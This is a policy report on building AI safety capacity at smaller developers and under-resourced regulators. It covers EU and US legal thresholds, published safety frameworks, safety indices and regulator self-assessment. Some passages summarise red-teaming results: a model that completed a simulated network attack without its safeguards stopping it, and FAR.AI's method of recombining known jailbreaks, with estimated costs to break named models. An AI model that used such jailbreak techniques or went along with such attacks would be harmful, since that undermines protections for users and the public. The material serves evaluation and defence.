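# Capacity building for safety at smaller AI developers and under-resourced regulators

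## Smaller developers, under-resourced regulators and the kinds of support

Capacity building is support meant to leave an organisation able to do a task itself after the support ends. In AI safety, the main recipients are companies that build AI models without the money and staff of the leading laboratories, and public bodies that must supervise AI but lack the means to do it. Governments, nonprofits, consultancies and larger developers offer them guidance, training, advice, experts on loan and shared testing. The main alternative is direct funding, which the developer or regulator spends as it chooses within the terms of a grant or budget. Very few studies have compared these options for AI, so much of the evidence on what works comes from other industries.

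### Who counts as small

A smaller developer is a company or laboratory that trains or substantially modifies AI models with far less money and staff than the leading laboratories. This description is relative, but legal definitions use fixed thresholds. The European Commission's *SME definition* classes a firm as a small or medium-sized enterprise if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A firm that belongs to a larger group may have to add the group's figures to its own. In July 2026 the EU wrote this definition into its AI Act, the 2024 law on AI systems and models in the European market, and added a class for larger companies called "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the limits for that class as fewer than 750 staff and either €150 million in turnover or €129 million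 on the balance sheet. Companies in both classes may use simpler technical documents and quality-management systems, and they face lower maximum fines.

The American threshold is much higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, place most of their duties on "large frontier developers". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines these as developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two figures. A company above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold has only a few duties. It must publish a basic report with each new model, avoid misleading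 statements about catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. It does not have to write a safety framework, a published policy explaining how a developer will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models.

None of these thresholds measures danger. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had roughly 300 employees when it released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. *Moonshot AI Eyes IPO as Kimi K3 Drives ARR to $300M* (Curry, 2026) put its annual recurring revenue at $300 million, which is below the American threshold, though the statutes count the previous year's actual revenue, not a running rate. Two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then tested the model's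 hacking ability and found it well behind the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading models. But it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies only to small and weakly protected systems, though many real systems fit that description.

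Moonshot is also well funded. Fortune (2026) reported that it raised $2 billion in May at a valuation above $20 billion. If such a company manages risk badly, a shortage of money is probably not the reason. California's legislators anticipated part of this problem in SB 53, where they found that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation.

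An under-resourced regulator is a public body with legal duties over AI but too little money, staff, expertise or authority to carry them out. The EU's AI Act requires each of the 27 member states to name a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that assess high-risk systems before they go on sale. Both authorities must have adequate technical, financial and human resources. States had to name them by 2 August 2025. By 17 June 2026, nine states had named both and six had named neither, according to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

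A body given powers to regulate AI may still have no staff to do the work. Irish Legal News' *No additional funding provided to bodies gaining AI regulation powers* reports that Irish bodies such as the Ombudsman for Children received AI powers without extra money. Kris Shrishak of the campaign group ICCL Enforce told the outlet that, to his group's knowledge, only the data protection commission had the necessary expertise. The EU's central AI Office, which alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, is better resourced but still short of staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that it had more than 125 staff and attributes the shortage to low pay, slow hiring and pressure to represent the member states. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the gap is widest in expertise on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

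### What each has to be able to do

Safety management is the routine work of identifying, measuring, reducing and overseeing the risks of an AI system, including assigning responsibility for decisions and checks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, shows roughly what this work involves for a developer.

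The developer starts with risk identification, analysing four risks in every case (cyberattacks, biological, chemical and similar weapons, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation) and looking for others that its own model might pose. Testing then measures how close the model is to a danger level the developer set in advance. One such level in the template is reached when a model succeeds half the time at hacking problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. Safeguards lower the risk through filters, user identity checks and monitoring for misuse, while security measures protect the model from theft. Decision rights specify who may approve or halt a release and on what evidence, and incident reporting covers what goes wrong afterwards.

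Official lists overlap heavily with this one. SB 53 names ten topics that a safety framework must cover, and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described nine processes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties that the AI Act puts on providers of the most advanced models: evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and security. That list omits decision rights, though SB 53 covers internal governance practices. Decision rights are easy to overlook in a company of thirty people, where whoever runs the safety tests may also have a product launch that depends on the results.

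A regulator has to make rules, gather information, test systems, investigate suspected breaches and enforce the law. Marcelin (2026) writes in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, that European market surveillance authorities can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Testing is the hardest of these powers to use without specialists. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that governments need their own evaluation methods to audit developers effectively, even though much of the most advanced testing will always happen inside the companies. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores a regulator's legal powers separately from its funding, staff and expertise, which seems right because a regulator can have all of these powers without any staff able to use them.

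### The kinds of support

Much of the help on offer is knowledge transfer, in which an organisation shares guidance, tools, tests or experience with one that lacks them. The cheapest form is a shared document or tool. METR put its template in the public domain, so any developer may copy it and fill in the placeholders. Each additional user costs METR almost nothing, whereas a grant is a single payment to one recipient. The developer still needs staff time to adapt the text, which a grant could pay for, and METR warns that the sample mitigations may not be sufficient for their risk levels.

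Training teaches an organisation's own staff to do the work. Shrishak warned that the Irish bodies' existing workloads would make it hard to train people, even though these bodies seem natural candidates for courses on AI testing and the AI Act. Unlike a free course, direct funding could pay for cover while staff are away.

In consulting, an outside specialist works on one organisation's particular problem. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, wrote its safety framework with the nonprofits METR and SaferAI. G42 is large, so this example illustrates the form of the support but not its effect on a small firm. A developer with a grant could buy the same advice, provided it knew it needed advice and could tell a good adviser from a bad one.

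A secondment lends an employee to another organisation for a fixed period. The European Commission has long borrowed civil servants from member states as "seconded national experts", whose home administrations keep paying their salaries. Secondment can get around the EU's pay scales and lengthy hiring procedures, which a bigger budget would not change by itself. If the lender is an AI company, however, secondment risks regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates.

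Institution building creates the mandates, procedures, records and roles that keep an organisation working when its staff change. UNESCO and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure run an EU-funded project of this type that helps national authorities turn their duties under the AI Act into daily routines. An authority with funding for inspectors still has to decide which cases they open first and where they record their findings.

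Pooled services let several organisations use one team of experts. For example, under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and, on request, national authorities. If each member state were instead funded to hire its own experts, 27 countries would be bidding for the same few specialists.

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which a company tests a product while a regulator advises and learns. Every EU member state must have at least one by August 2027, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that smaller companies will get priority in any sandbox that the AI Office sets up at EU level. Unlike a grant, a sandbox gives the company advice on its own product. But sandboxes draw on expertise that under-resourced regulators lack. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) points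 out that sandboxes for financial technology were extremely resource-intensive because they needed hands-on supervision.

Direct funding can go to regulators or developers. New York will fund the office that administers the RAISE Act by charging large frontier developers proportionate shares of its cost. In the EU, developers that qualify as SMEs can apply for research and innovation grants. Funding is the most flexible kind of support, so it is also the least certain to be spent on safety.

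Consultants, seconded experts and pooled panels can all do a task for an organisation without teaching it anything. If a consultant writes a company's safety framework and leaves, and nobody there can revise it for the next model, the company has not gained capacity. For some tasks that may be acceptable. A small country may never need its own team to test models for biological risks as long as it can keep using someone else's, but then that service has to be permanent and should be budgeted for accordingly.

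### From support to fewer harms

Support prevents harm only if several steps succeed. Someone provides guidance, a course or an expert, and people in the receiving organisation learn something they can use. The organisation then changes what it does, for example by running a test it used to skip or delaying a release after a bad result, and that change prevents some harm. Support for regulators needs an extra step, because better inspections prevent harm only if they change what developers do.

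Each link can fail. Learning depends on absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to recognise, understand and apply outside knowledge, and a company with no safety staff may lack the background to follow even an excellent guide. Changing practice takes authority and motive as well as knowledge. SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and the separate verbs matter because a company can write and publish a framework without implementing or complying with it.

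This is why counts of people trained or guides published measure only the start. Suppose a nonprofit teaches 200 engineers at small developers to test models for hacking ability. Afterwards 120 can run the tests correctly, and 40 of those work in companies where a bad result would actually hold up a release. The annual report will give the figure of 200, while the course has changed practice for 40 people at most, and nobody yet knows how many attacks it has prevented. (The numbers are invented.)

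It is difficult to measure whether support reduces harm. SB 53 treats a single incident as catastrophic only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and such incidents are too rare to compare between developers that received support and those that did not. Smaller incidents are more frequent, but a developer that has just learned to look for them will report more of them, so a rising count may be a sign that the support is working. In most cases, the best available measure is whether practices have changed, as checked by someone other than the support provider.

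For regulators, the equivalent mistake is to measure capacity by counting legal powers. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of disinformation laws around the world, concludes that formal powers do not by themselves indicate enforcement capacity. It also warns that visible enforcement may cluster in countries with better administration and reporting. It could not separate the effects of legislative changes from those of extra capacity when both arrived in the same period. It proposes recording staffing, funding, caseloads, dedicated enforcement units and published enforcement outcomes. Of these, only caseloads and outcomes show anything about what a regulator does with its resources.

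### Why evidence from other sectors, and how far it carries

AI regulation is too young to have produced much evidence. Many European authorities do not yet exist, most sandboxes have not opened, and the first American state laws on frontier models are a year old or less. Other fields have had decades to produce evidence. In workplace safety, thousands of small firms face real hazards without employing a specialist, and researchers can compare their injury records. In medicines regulation, national authorities of very unequal strength all assess complicated products made by large foreign companies. In pollution control, researchers can compare measured chimney emissions with what the inspector or auditor reported. In experiments with small businesses, researchers have randomly assigned training, consulting or cash, which is the closest available to a fair test of support against direct funding.

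The main objection to such borrowing appears in a chapter by Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute in UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025). He writes that policymakers often look to aviation and nuclear power as models, but that regulation in those industries assumes engineers can specify a system completely, trace its chains of cause and effect, and contain its risks by design. An AI model's behaviour emerges from training on data, in ways often opaque even to its developers, and the same model may be used in a hospital, a bank or a chatbot. People also disagree about what a safe AI system would be, whereas preventing a plane crash is a finite technical goal.

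Zandermann overstates parts of the contrast. The argument describes AI systems as continuously evolving, but many released models stay fixed until the developer updates them. The objection is still strong for technical standards. An aircraft regulator can certify a part against a known failure rate, but nobody can yet do the same for a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack. A finding that a particular standard or inspection checklist made reactors safer should therefore carry very little weight for AI.

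The objection is much weaker against findings about how organisations learn. Whether the owner of a small firm reads a guide, whether trained inspectors stay in their jobs, and whether advice lasts after the adviser leaves depend mostly on time, incentives and management, and only a little on the technology. Zandermann himself draws on financial supervision and public health for parts of OBSERVE, his proposed model for AI regulators, because authorities in those fields also had to learn from experience where fixed rules could not cover everything. The findings do seem to need adjusting for AI's faster pace of change. A course or manual will go out of date sooner than one on scaffolding or solvents, and effects that lasted for years in another sector may fade more quickly.

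A good trial from workplace safety can help predict whether support will change what a small AI developer does, but only evidence about AI can show whether the new practice makes its models safer. A factory inspector can see whether a guard covers a blade, and long experience has linked guards to fewer lost fingers. No comparable record yet links a given AI safeguard to fewer attacks or accidents.

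## Finding out whether knowledge, staff, authority or motive is missing

A company may run no safety tests because it does not know how, because nobody on its staff is free to do it, because its engineers lack the power to act on a bad result, or because its managers do not care much about the answer. These cases look alike from outside, but a free testing guide would help only in the first. Anyone offering support therefore has to find out whether a developer or regulator is short of knowledge, staff, authority (the power to act on a finding, for example by delaying a release or fining a company) or motive.

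### Why the scarcest input matters most

A simple model makes the reasoning explicit. Score each input from 0 (absent) to 1 (as much as the task needs), and let the quality of an organisation's safety practice be the product:

quality = knowledge × staff × authority × motive

Because the inputs are multiplied, each is worth little without the others, and a zero for any input makes the result zero. An invented company with 0.4 for knowledge, 0.8 for staff, 1 for authority and 0.2 for motive would score 0.064 for its practice. A course that raises knowledge by 0.4 doubles this to 0.128. An equal rise in motive, perhaps because an inspector is coming, triples it to 0.192. In general, adding *d* to an input of *x* multiplies the score by 1 + *d*/*x*, so the same increase helps most where *x* is smallest. More authority would do nothing for this company, and hiring enough people to raise staff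 to 1 would lift the score only to 0.08.

The model also gives a larger gain when inputs are raised together. Raising both knowledge and motive gives 0.384, a gain of 0.32, while the separate gains add up to only 0.192. Cost can change which input to raise first. The rise in motive is worth twice the rise in knowledge, so if it costs more than twice as much as the course, the course is better value even though knowledge is not the scarcest input.

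Much depends on the choice to multiply. The same company looks different under other rules:

| How the inputs combine | At the start | Knowledge +0.4 | Motive +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.064 | 0.128 | 0.192 |
| Lowest input sets the quality | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The second rule suits a task with one hard bottleneck. If nobody is willing to hold up a release, better tests change nothing. The average suits inputs that can replace one another, so it hardly matters which one the support provides. Knowledge and staff are often like this. A good automated test suite saves engineers' time, and an outside testing firm can stand in for both knowledge and staff. Suppose a company buys testing of quality 0.7 and has in-house skill of 0.3. Training its engineers up to 0.6 would improve nothing this year, although multiplying the two scores would predict a doubling.

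The inputs also affect each other. A company that badly wants safe AI will hire people and look for guides, so low motive may cause a company's other shortages. In that case, the model understates how much motive matters. Nobody can measure these inputs precisely, so the numbers are useful only for deciding what to ask first.

### Twelve published safety frameworks

Safety frameworks offer some evidence on what developers lack. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published in line with their pledges at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The team works at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention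 and 100% on one it addressed in an exemplary way, and tentative wording such as "we may" scored lower than firm wording such as "we will". One researcher scored three of the groups, a second scored the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency.

Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. (The study's summary gives 51% because it uses a lower figure for one of the four groups.) The low scores mean little on their own, since the team deliberately chose a standard that no AI company yet meets. The gap between 18% and 54% is more informative because it compares AI companies with each other.

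Money explains little of that gap in scores among the larger companies. Google DeepMind scored 20% and NVIDIA 16%, both below the Abu Dhabi group G42 at 24%. Money may explain more at the bottom of the ranking, where Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%) have far smaller AI budgets than the leaders.

The gap is widest for governance, meaning who decides, who advises and who checks. The best available provisions would score 75%, while the median is 20%. For risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable, the figures are 39% and 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, which have long used risk committees and internal auditors, but that good methods for analysing AI risk may still need to be developed.

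The individual scores fit this. G42 earned 90% for a management committee that brings together its heads of responsible AI and technology risk and its top lawyer, while the median company earned nothing. Anthropic earned 75% for an executive who oversees its framework, and eight companies earned nothing. But no company reached 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms an outsider could check. There is almost nothing to copy on that point, and the research does not yet support a guide to it.

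Governance has the most material ready for knowledge transfer, but that material has been public all along. Any of these companies can read G42's framework in an afternoon, so if they have not adopted a risk committee, ignorance is probably not the main reason. Small developers may be a partial exception, because reading about a committee does not teach them how to run one. A firm of thirty people also cannot staff a committee, a risk officer and an internal audit team. It needs a smaller arrangement, such as one outside person with the right to see test results before a release. Criteria adapted from large industries may undervalue such an arrangement.

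Provisions that a company deletes from its safety framework are better evidence of what it lacks than provisions it never included, because a company that deletes a provision cannot have lacked the knowledge to write it. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and its final version of August 2025 dropped them. Google DeepMind once named three internal councils with roles in its framework, and a later version mentions only an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues caution that a deletion may reflect a lesson learned, or a change in what the company publishes rather than in what it does. Neither would be a reason to send the company a guide.

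All these scores measure what companies' documents say, not what the companies do. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A careful company with a thin document would score too low. The 54% figure is also probably somewhat too high, because it uses the highest of twelve judgements on every criterion and so includes the scorers' most lenient marks. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, as disclosed in the study, so G42's third place is poor evidence that outside advice works.

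The study leaves out the companies that may need help most. Six other companies, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), made the Seoul pledge but published nothing.

### Low grades and lack of will

Both companies appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies from 0 to 4.3 in six areas, using 37 indicators, public evidence up to 3 June and a 35-question survey of the companies. The "current harms" area covers results on safety benchmarks, protections such as watermarking, and the record of incidents.

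| Company | Overall grade | Answered the survey | Published a framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Yes | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Yes | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Yes | Yes | D- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Yes | No | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | No | No | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | No | Yes | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No | No | D- |
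| Mistral | F (0.33) | No | No | F |

Lack of motive could explain the lowest grades, since xAI is among the best-funded AI companies in the world and the other low-scoring companies could fill in a free template. But silence also lowers grades. The four companies that did not answer the survey had the four lowest scores, which would happen by chance only once in 126 times. Either reviewers marked companies down for lack of evidence, or companies with little to show chose not to answer. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice.

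Comparing Z.ai with Alibaba Cloud gives limited evidence of whether answering the survey affects a company's score. Both are Chinese, neither has published a framework, and they have the same grade for current harms. Only Z.ai answered the survey, and its overall score is 0.01 higher, so answering seems to have barely raised its score.

xAI's history points the other way. It had answered before, and in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), it scored 1.17. After it stopped answering, it fell by a full grade in governance and in information sharing, the areas that depend most on what a company discloses. In the other four areas it fell by a third of a grade or not at all. Silence probably accounts for part of that drop, though Z.ai fell too, from 1.12 to 0.88, and the institute had meanwhile added two indicators and a panel member.

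Low grades for current harms are harder to attribute to a lack of disclosure, because outsiders can run benchmarks and read about incidents without a company's help. xAI failed this category after reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of children on a large scale. Mistral also failed and DeepSeek nearly did, and reviewers found both well behind the others on benchmarks. Z.ai did better than Meta in this category, and Z.ai's low overall score comes mostly from missing documents and plans.

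Bad results can also come from inability, so showing weak motive takes more direct evidence. There is quite a lot of such evidence about xAI. The reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team, though the company could easily pay for one, and the deleted thresholds also suggest weak motive. More money or another guide would probably change little at xAI.

Mistral's case is less certain. The reviewers wrote that its leaders play down and sometimes dismiss the most serious risks, and the company has not kept its Seoul pledge. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP his staff had contacted Mistral many times. Mistral replied that the index does not suit its way of developing models, which users can download and modify. The objection has some merit because a developer cannot filter or monitor a model running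 on someone else's computer. An indicator such as protection against later retraining therefore partly measures the decision to release openly. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and they did better on current harms. Mistral may also have an unpublished framework, since the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to supply one to the AI Office. On balance, a lack of motive seems the likelier problem at Mistral.

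It is hard to tell from the evidence whether DeepSeek is unwilling to do safety work or secretive about it. Among the low scorers, Z.ai looks like the best candidate for knowledge transfer because it answers questions, has a dedicated safety team and has some incident procedures. The reviewers' main complaint was that it leaves long-term strategy to the Chinese government, which suggests that a request from its regulator would influence it more than advice from a foreign nonprofit.

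The index has a further weakness as a guide to motive. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could decline to sign and still test its models carefully.

Someone who wants to help could learn more from making a small offer than from any ranking. For example, a nonprofit could offer a developer a free, confidential review of its latest safety tests. Cost and fear of publicity would be unlikely reasons to refuse, though a very small team might lack the time. Accepting the review would show little about the developer's motive until it acted on a finding it disliked.

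### How regulators assess themselves

Nobody publishes a comparable ranking of AI regulators, so most of the evidence on their shortages comes from the regulators themselves. The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a study for the British government, drew on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes. They described four common obstacles: limited knowledge and skills, scarce resources, trouble with leadership and attitudes, and poor coordination between regulators. The first three correspond roughly to knowledge, staff and motive. Authority is not on the list, although interviewees wanted someone to map where AI fell between existing regulators' powers. The four-factor model leaves out coordination, so a regulator could score 1 on every input and still fail because it and another regulator each expect the other to act.

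In February 2024 the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* asked key regulators, alongside £10 million of support, to publish their plans for AI by 30 April, including an account of their own capability gaps. Other regulators got no deadline, and the AI Standards Hub, a partnership led by the Turing Institute, pointed out that this might affect their priorities. If so, the exercise would miss some of the regulators with the least capacity to spare.

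The Turing Institute then produced a common method for finding such gaps, *The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool*. The framework sets out what a regulator must be able to do at each stage of its work and in each activity within a stage. The tool is a spreadsheet in which staff rate their organisation against that list, at whichever of three levels of detail they need:

- The summary assessment gives a broad picture of the whole organisation.
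- The regulatory stage assessment looks at one part of the regulatory process.
- The regulatory activity assessment looks at a single task within a stage.

The levels suit people in different jobs. For example, a regulator's chief executive might complete the summary and find the organisation reasonably strong on rules but weak on enforcement. The head of enforcement could then assess that stage and find that the weakness lies in investigations. The investigators, assessing their own activities, might report that they can demand a company's test results but cannot judge whether the tests were any good. That finding is far more useful than "we need more AI expertise".

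The right remedy for a gap depends on its cause. If these investigators never learned how to read such results, a course would help. If the only colleague who can read them has forty other cases, an extra post would help. If the regulator has no power to order a second test, even an expert reader could not settle the matter without a change in the law.

### The limits of self-assessment

Self-assessment is inexpensive, and staff know things that no outsider could see, but it is more reliable for staff and authority than for knowledge and motive. A regulator can count its specialists and look up its powers in a statute. It is much worse at judging its own knowledge, because people who have never tested an AI model do not know what they would miss. Hardly any organisation will report that its leaders are not interested in safety.

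Tools of this kind also encourage people to fill in the form and do nothing more. RAIUK's *Frameworks and Toolkits* (2025), from the research programme Responsible AI UK, lists "checkbox compliance", a false sense of security and the lack of any measure of success beyond self-assessment among the weaknesses of existing toolkits. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a similar complaint about AI governance in the public sector and called for stronger independent scrutiny, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026).

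Comparing an organisation only with its own past avoids part of the problem. The Australian Department of Finance's *About the Regulator Maturity Self-Assessment tool* describes a tool, not specific to AI, that lets regulators measure progress against their previous results. If a regulator overrates itself by the same amount every year, the trend will still be right. But training can change the standard staff use to rate themselves. Inspectors who have just learned how hard it is to test a model may rate themselves lower than they did before the course, which would make a good course look like a failure.

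Self-assessment becomes even less reliable when funding depends on it. Suppose a ministry divides £10 million between two equally capable regulators in proportion to the gaps they report. An honest score for each would be 0.5 out of 1, but one reports 0.5 and the other reports 0.3. The honest regulator has a reported gap of 0.5 and receives about £4.2 million, while the other has a reported gap of 0.7 and receives about £5.8 million. If the ministry pays for improvement instead, both have a reason to score themselves low at the start and high at the end, whether or not they improve. If it pays only regulators that show they can use the money well, both have a reason to exaggerate their strengths. Publishing the assessments also gives regulators a reason to understate their weaknesses, because the companies they supervise can read about them.

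*Regulatory aspects of national AI plan partially complete, UK govt says* (MLex, 2026) reports that a government progress report cited further funding for regulators' AI capabilities, so the incentive is likely to persist in Britain. A ministry could reduce the distortion by letting regulators keep the detailed self-assessment private and asking for different evidence when they apply for money. A practical exercise would work well. An outside examiner gives the regulator's staff the technical file of an imaginary AI system with ten planted faults, counts how many they find, and repeats the exercise with a new file after the support ends. A regulator could still fail the first round on purpose, but its staff would have to overlook faults in front of an examiner, which is harder than entering a lower score in a self-assessment. The exercise also helps to show which input is missing. If staff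 find eight of the faults when given a free week but never open such files in their ordinary work, they do not need a training course.

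## Sharing guidance, tools and tests with smaller developers

Published guides, free software and ready-made tests are the cheapest help to provide to a developer that mainly lacks knowledge. The developer bears most of the expense, because it has to work out how to use somebody else's test to make a decision about its own model.

### From a published test to a release decision

Suppose a government institute has built a test of whether a model can break into a simulated computer network, and a company of thirty people plans to release a model next month. For the company to run the test, the institute first has to put what its staff know into a form that others can use. Britain's AI Security Institute does this with Inspect, free testing software released in May 2024, according to Jackson's *UK Government Introduces Self-Assessment Tool to Help Businesses Manage AI Use* (2024). An Inspect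 test has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model attempts them, and a scorer that marks the answers. The test files record what the testers did, but not everything they learned, such as which strange results usually come from a software fault.

Somebody at the company then has to find the test. A safety specialist would probably hear about it from colleagues, but a company without a specialist has nobody assigned to look for such tests.

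Understanding the test is harder than finding it, and absorptive capacity matters most at this step. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal popularized the term in a 1990 article, *Absorptive Capacity*, about why some firms profit from outside research and others do not. They argued that a firm's absorptive capacity depends largely on what it already knows about related subjects. A firm that does its own research therefore gains both the results and staff who are better able to use other people's results. Cohen and Levinthal also warned that a firm that invests too late may stop noticing what it is missing. The article is about commercial innovation, so it is not evidence about AI safety, but the same mechanism easily applies there.

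Suppose the company's model completes only 5% of the hacking tasks. The model may be bad at hacking, it may have refused to try, or a fault may have cut it off from the tools it needed. An experienced tester would read the records of the attempts before trusting the score, while a beginner might report that the model is safe. A clearer manual would help a little, but an engineer who had run such tests before would help much more.

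The company also has to adapt the test. To see what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers need a version with as few safeguards as possible, and a small company may never have made one. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests of severe risks. At 20 days each, the same two engineers would need 16 weeks to test for the code's four named risks one after another, but this company wants to release its model in one month.

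Even a correct test result changes nothing unless the company has decided beforehand what score would be too dangerous and who can delay the release. Otherwise, its managers will be setting that limit when they already have a launch date to meet.

### What developers can use now

Much of the published guidance comes from the leading companies and from METR. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, publishes reports on how its members manage severe risks. One report distinguishes two thresholds that a newcomer could easily confuse. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that would be dangerous without extra safeguards, and an "acceptable deployment threshold" marks how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place. The report leaves methods for testing and for building safeguards to separate technical papers. It also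 mentions forums where frontier developers voluntarily tell each other about problems. A small company outside those forums can read the reports but doesn't see these disclosures.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sets excerpts from twelve published frameworks side by side, so a developer can see how others worded the same commitment. It also records which of nine common elements each framework contains. G42's has all nine, Magic's has seven, Naver's has five and Cohere's has four. The least common element is a commitment to full elicitation, which means testing that brings out everything a model can do. Seven frameworks include it, but Magic's, Naver's and Cohere's do not. We would expect this if absorptive capacity matters, since elicitation takes more prior knowledge than most of the other elements. But xAI and NVIDIA also leave it out, and both can afford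 to hire experts.

The British government's AI Management Essentials, a free questionnaire launched in November 2024, is aimed more directly at small firms. It covers how a company uses AI, manages the risks and informs the people affected. As Jackson reported, it examines a company's processes and does not test its products. A rating and a list of recommended actions were due only after a consultation that closed in January 2025, so the first users could identify weaknesses but got no advice on fixing them. The questionnaire probably suits a firm that puts AI into ordinary products better than one that trains models with hacking skills.

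A developer can download open safeguard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, to check users' requests and its own model's answers. gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy that the developer supplies, so somebody still has to write a good one. These filters are reliable only when the developer runs its own model on its own computers, so they are of little help to the many smaller developers that release their models openly.

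In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI began publishing comparisons of how well such safeguards hold up. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI split known jailbreaks, the techniques that get past a model's safeguards, into parts and automatically recombined them into several hundred thousand prompts. It called an attack "universal" if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cyberattacks, and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find one. For xAI's Grok 4.5 the estimated cost was $58 across all fields and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro it was under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

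Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that every frontier model should withstand. It includes only attacks that other developers already defend against in their products. The standard is similar to the 54% score that a company could reach by matching the best published framework on every point, except that FAR.AI tests products rather than documents. A small developer could use the standard to decide what to fix first. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a known defence, but also that the best safeguards took more than a year of steady investment. For a company with two spare engineers, the investment needed matters more than the fact that a defence is known. The two weak models came from Google and xAI, so money and access to published methods are not enough.

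There is very little public evidence that smaller developers use any of this material. FAR.AI's first ranking covered four leading models, none from a smaller company. Smaller developers' frameworks resemble METR's list, but this could be because they copied it or because of the Seoul pledge, which some companies made at the 2024 summit and others joined later. G42's framework has all nine elements on the list, but METR helped write it, which may have made a match more likely. Publishers could learn more with little effort by searching smaller developers' model cards for results from the tests they published, then asking a few of those developers whether a result had ever delayed a release.

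### What the EU code offers smaller signatories

Developers of general-purpose models can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including small ones such as Pleias and LINAGORA. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, works on applying the code consistently.

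Most of the small signatories probably do not need the chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the full text with a statement by the experts who drafted this chapter, including Zacherl. They assumed that it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. But the AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the Act's threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission narrows the definition, many more small developers will have to deal with these rules.

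The chapter allows simpler compliance for SMEs and small mid-caps:

| Task | Usual way to comply | Smaller signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing risk management | A board committee or independent body | One board member may take the main responsibility |
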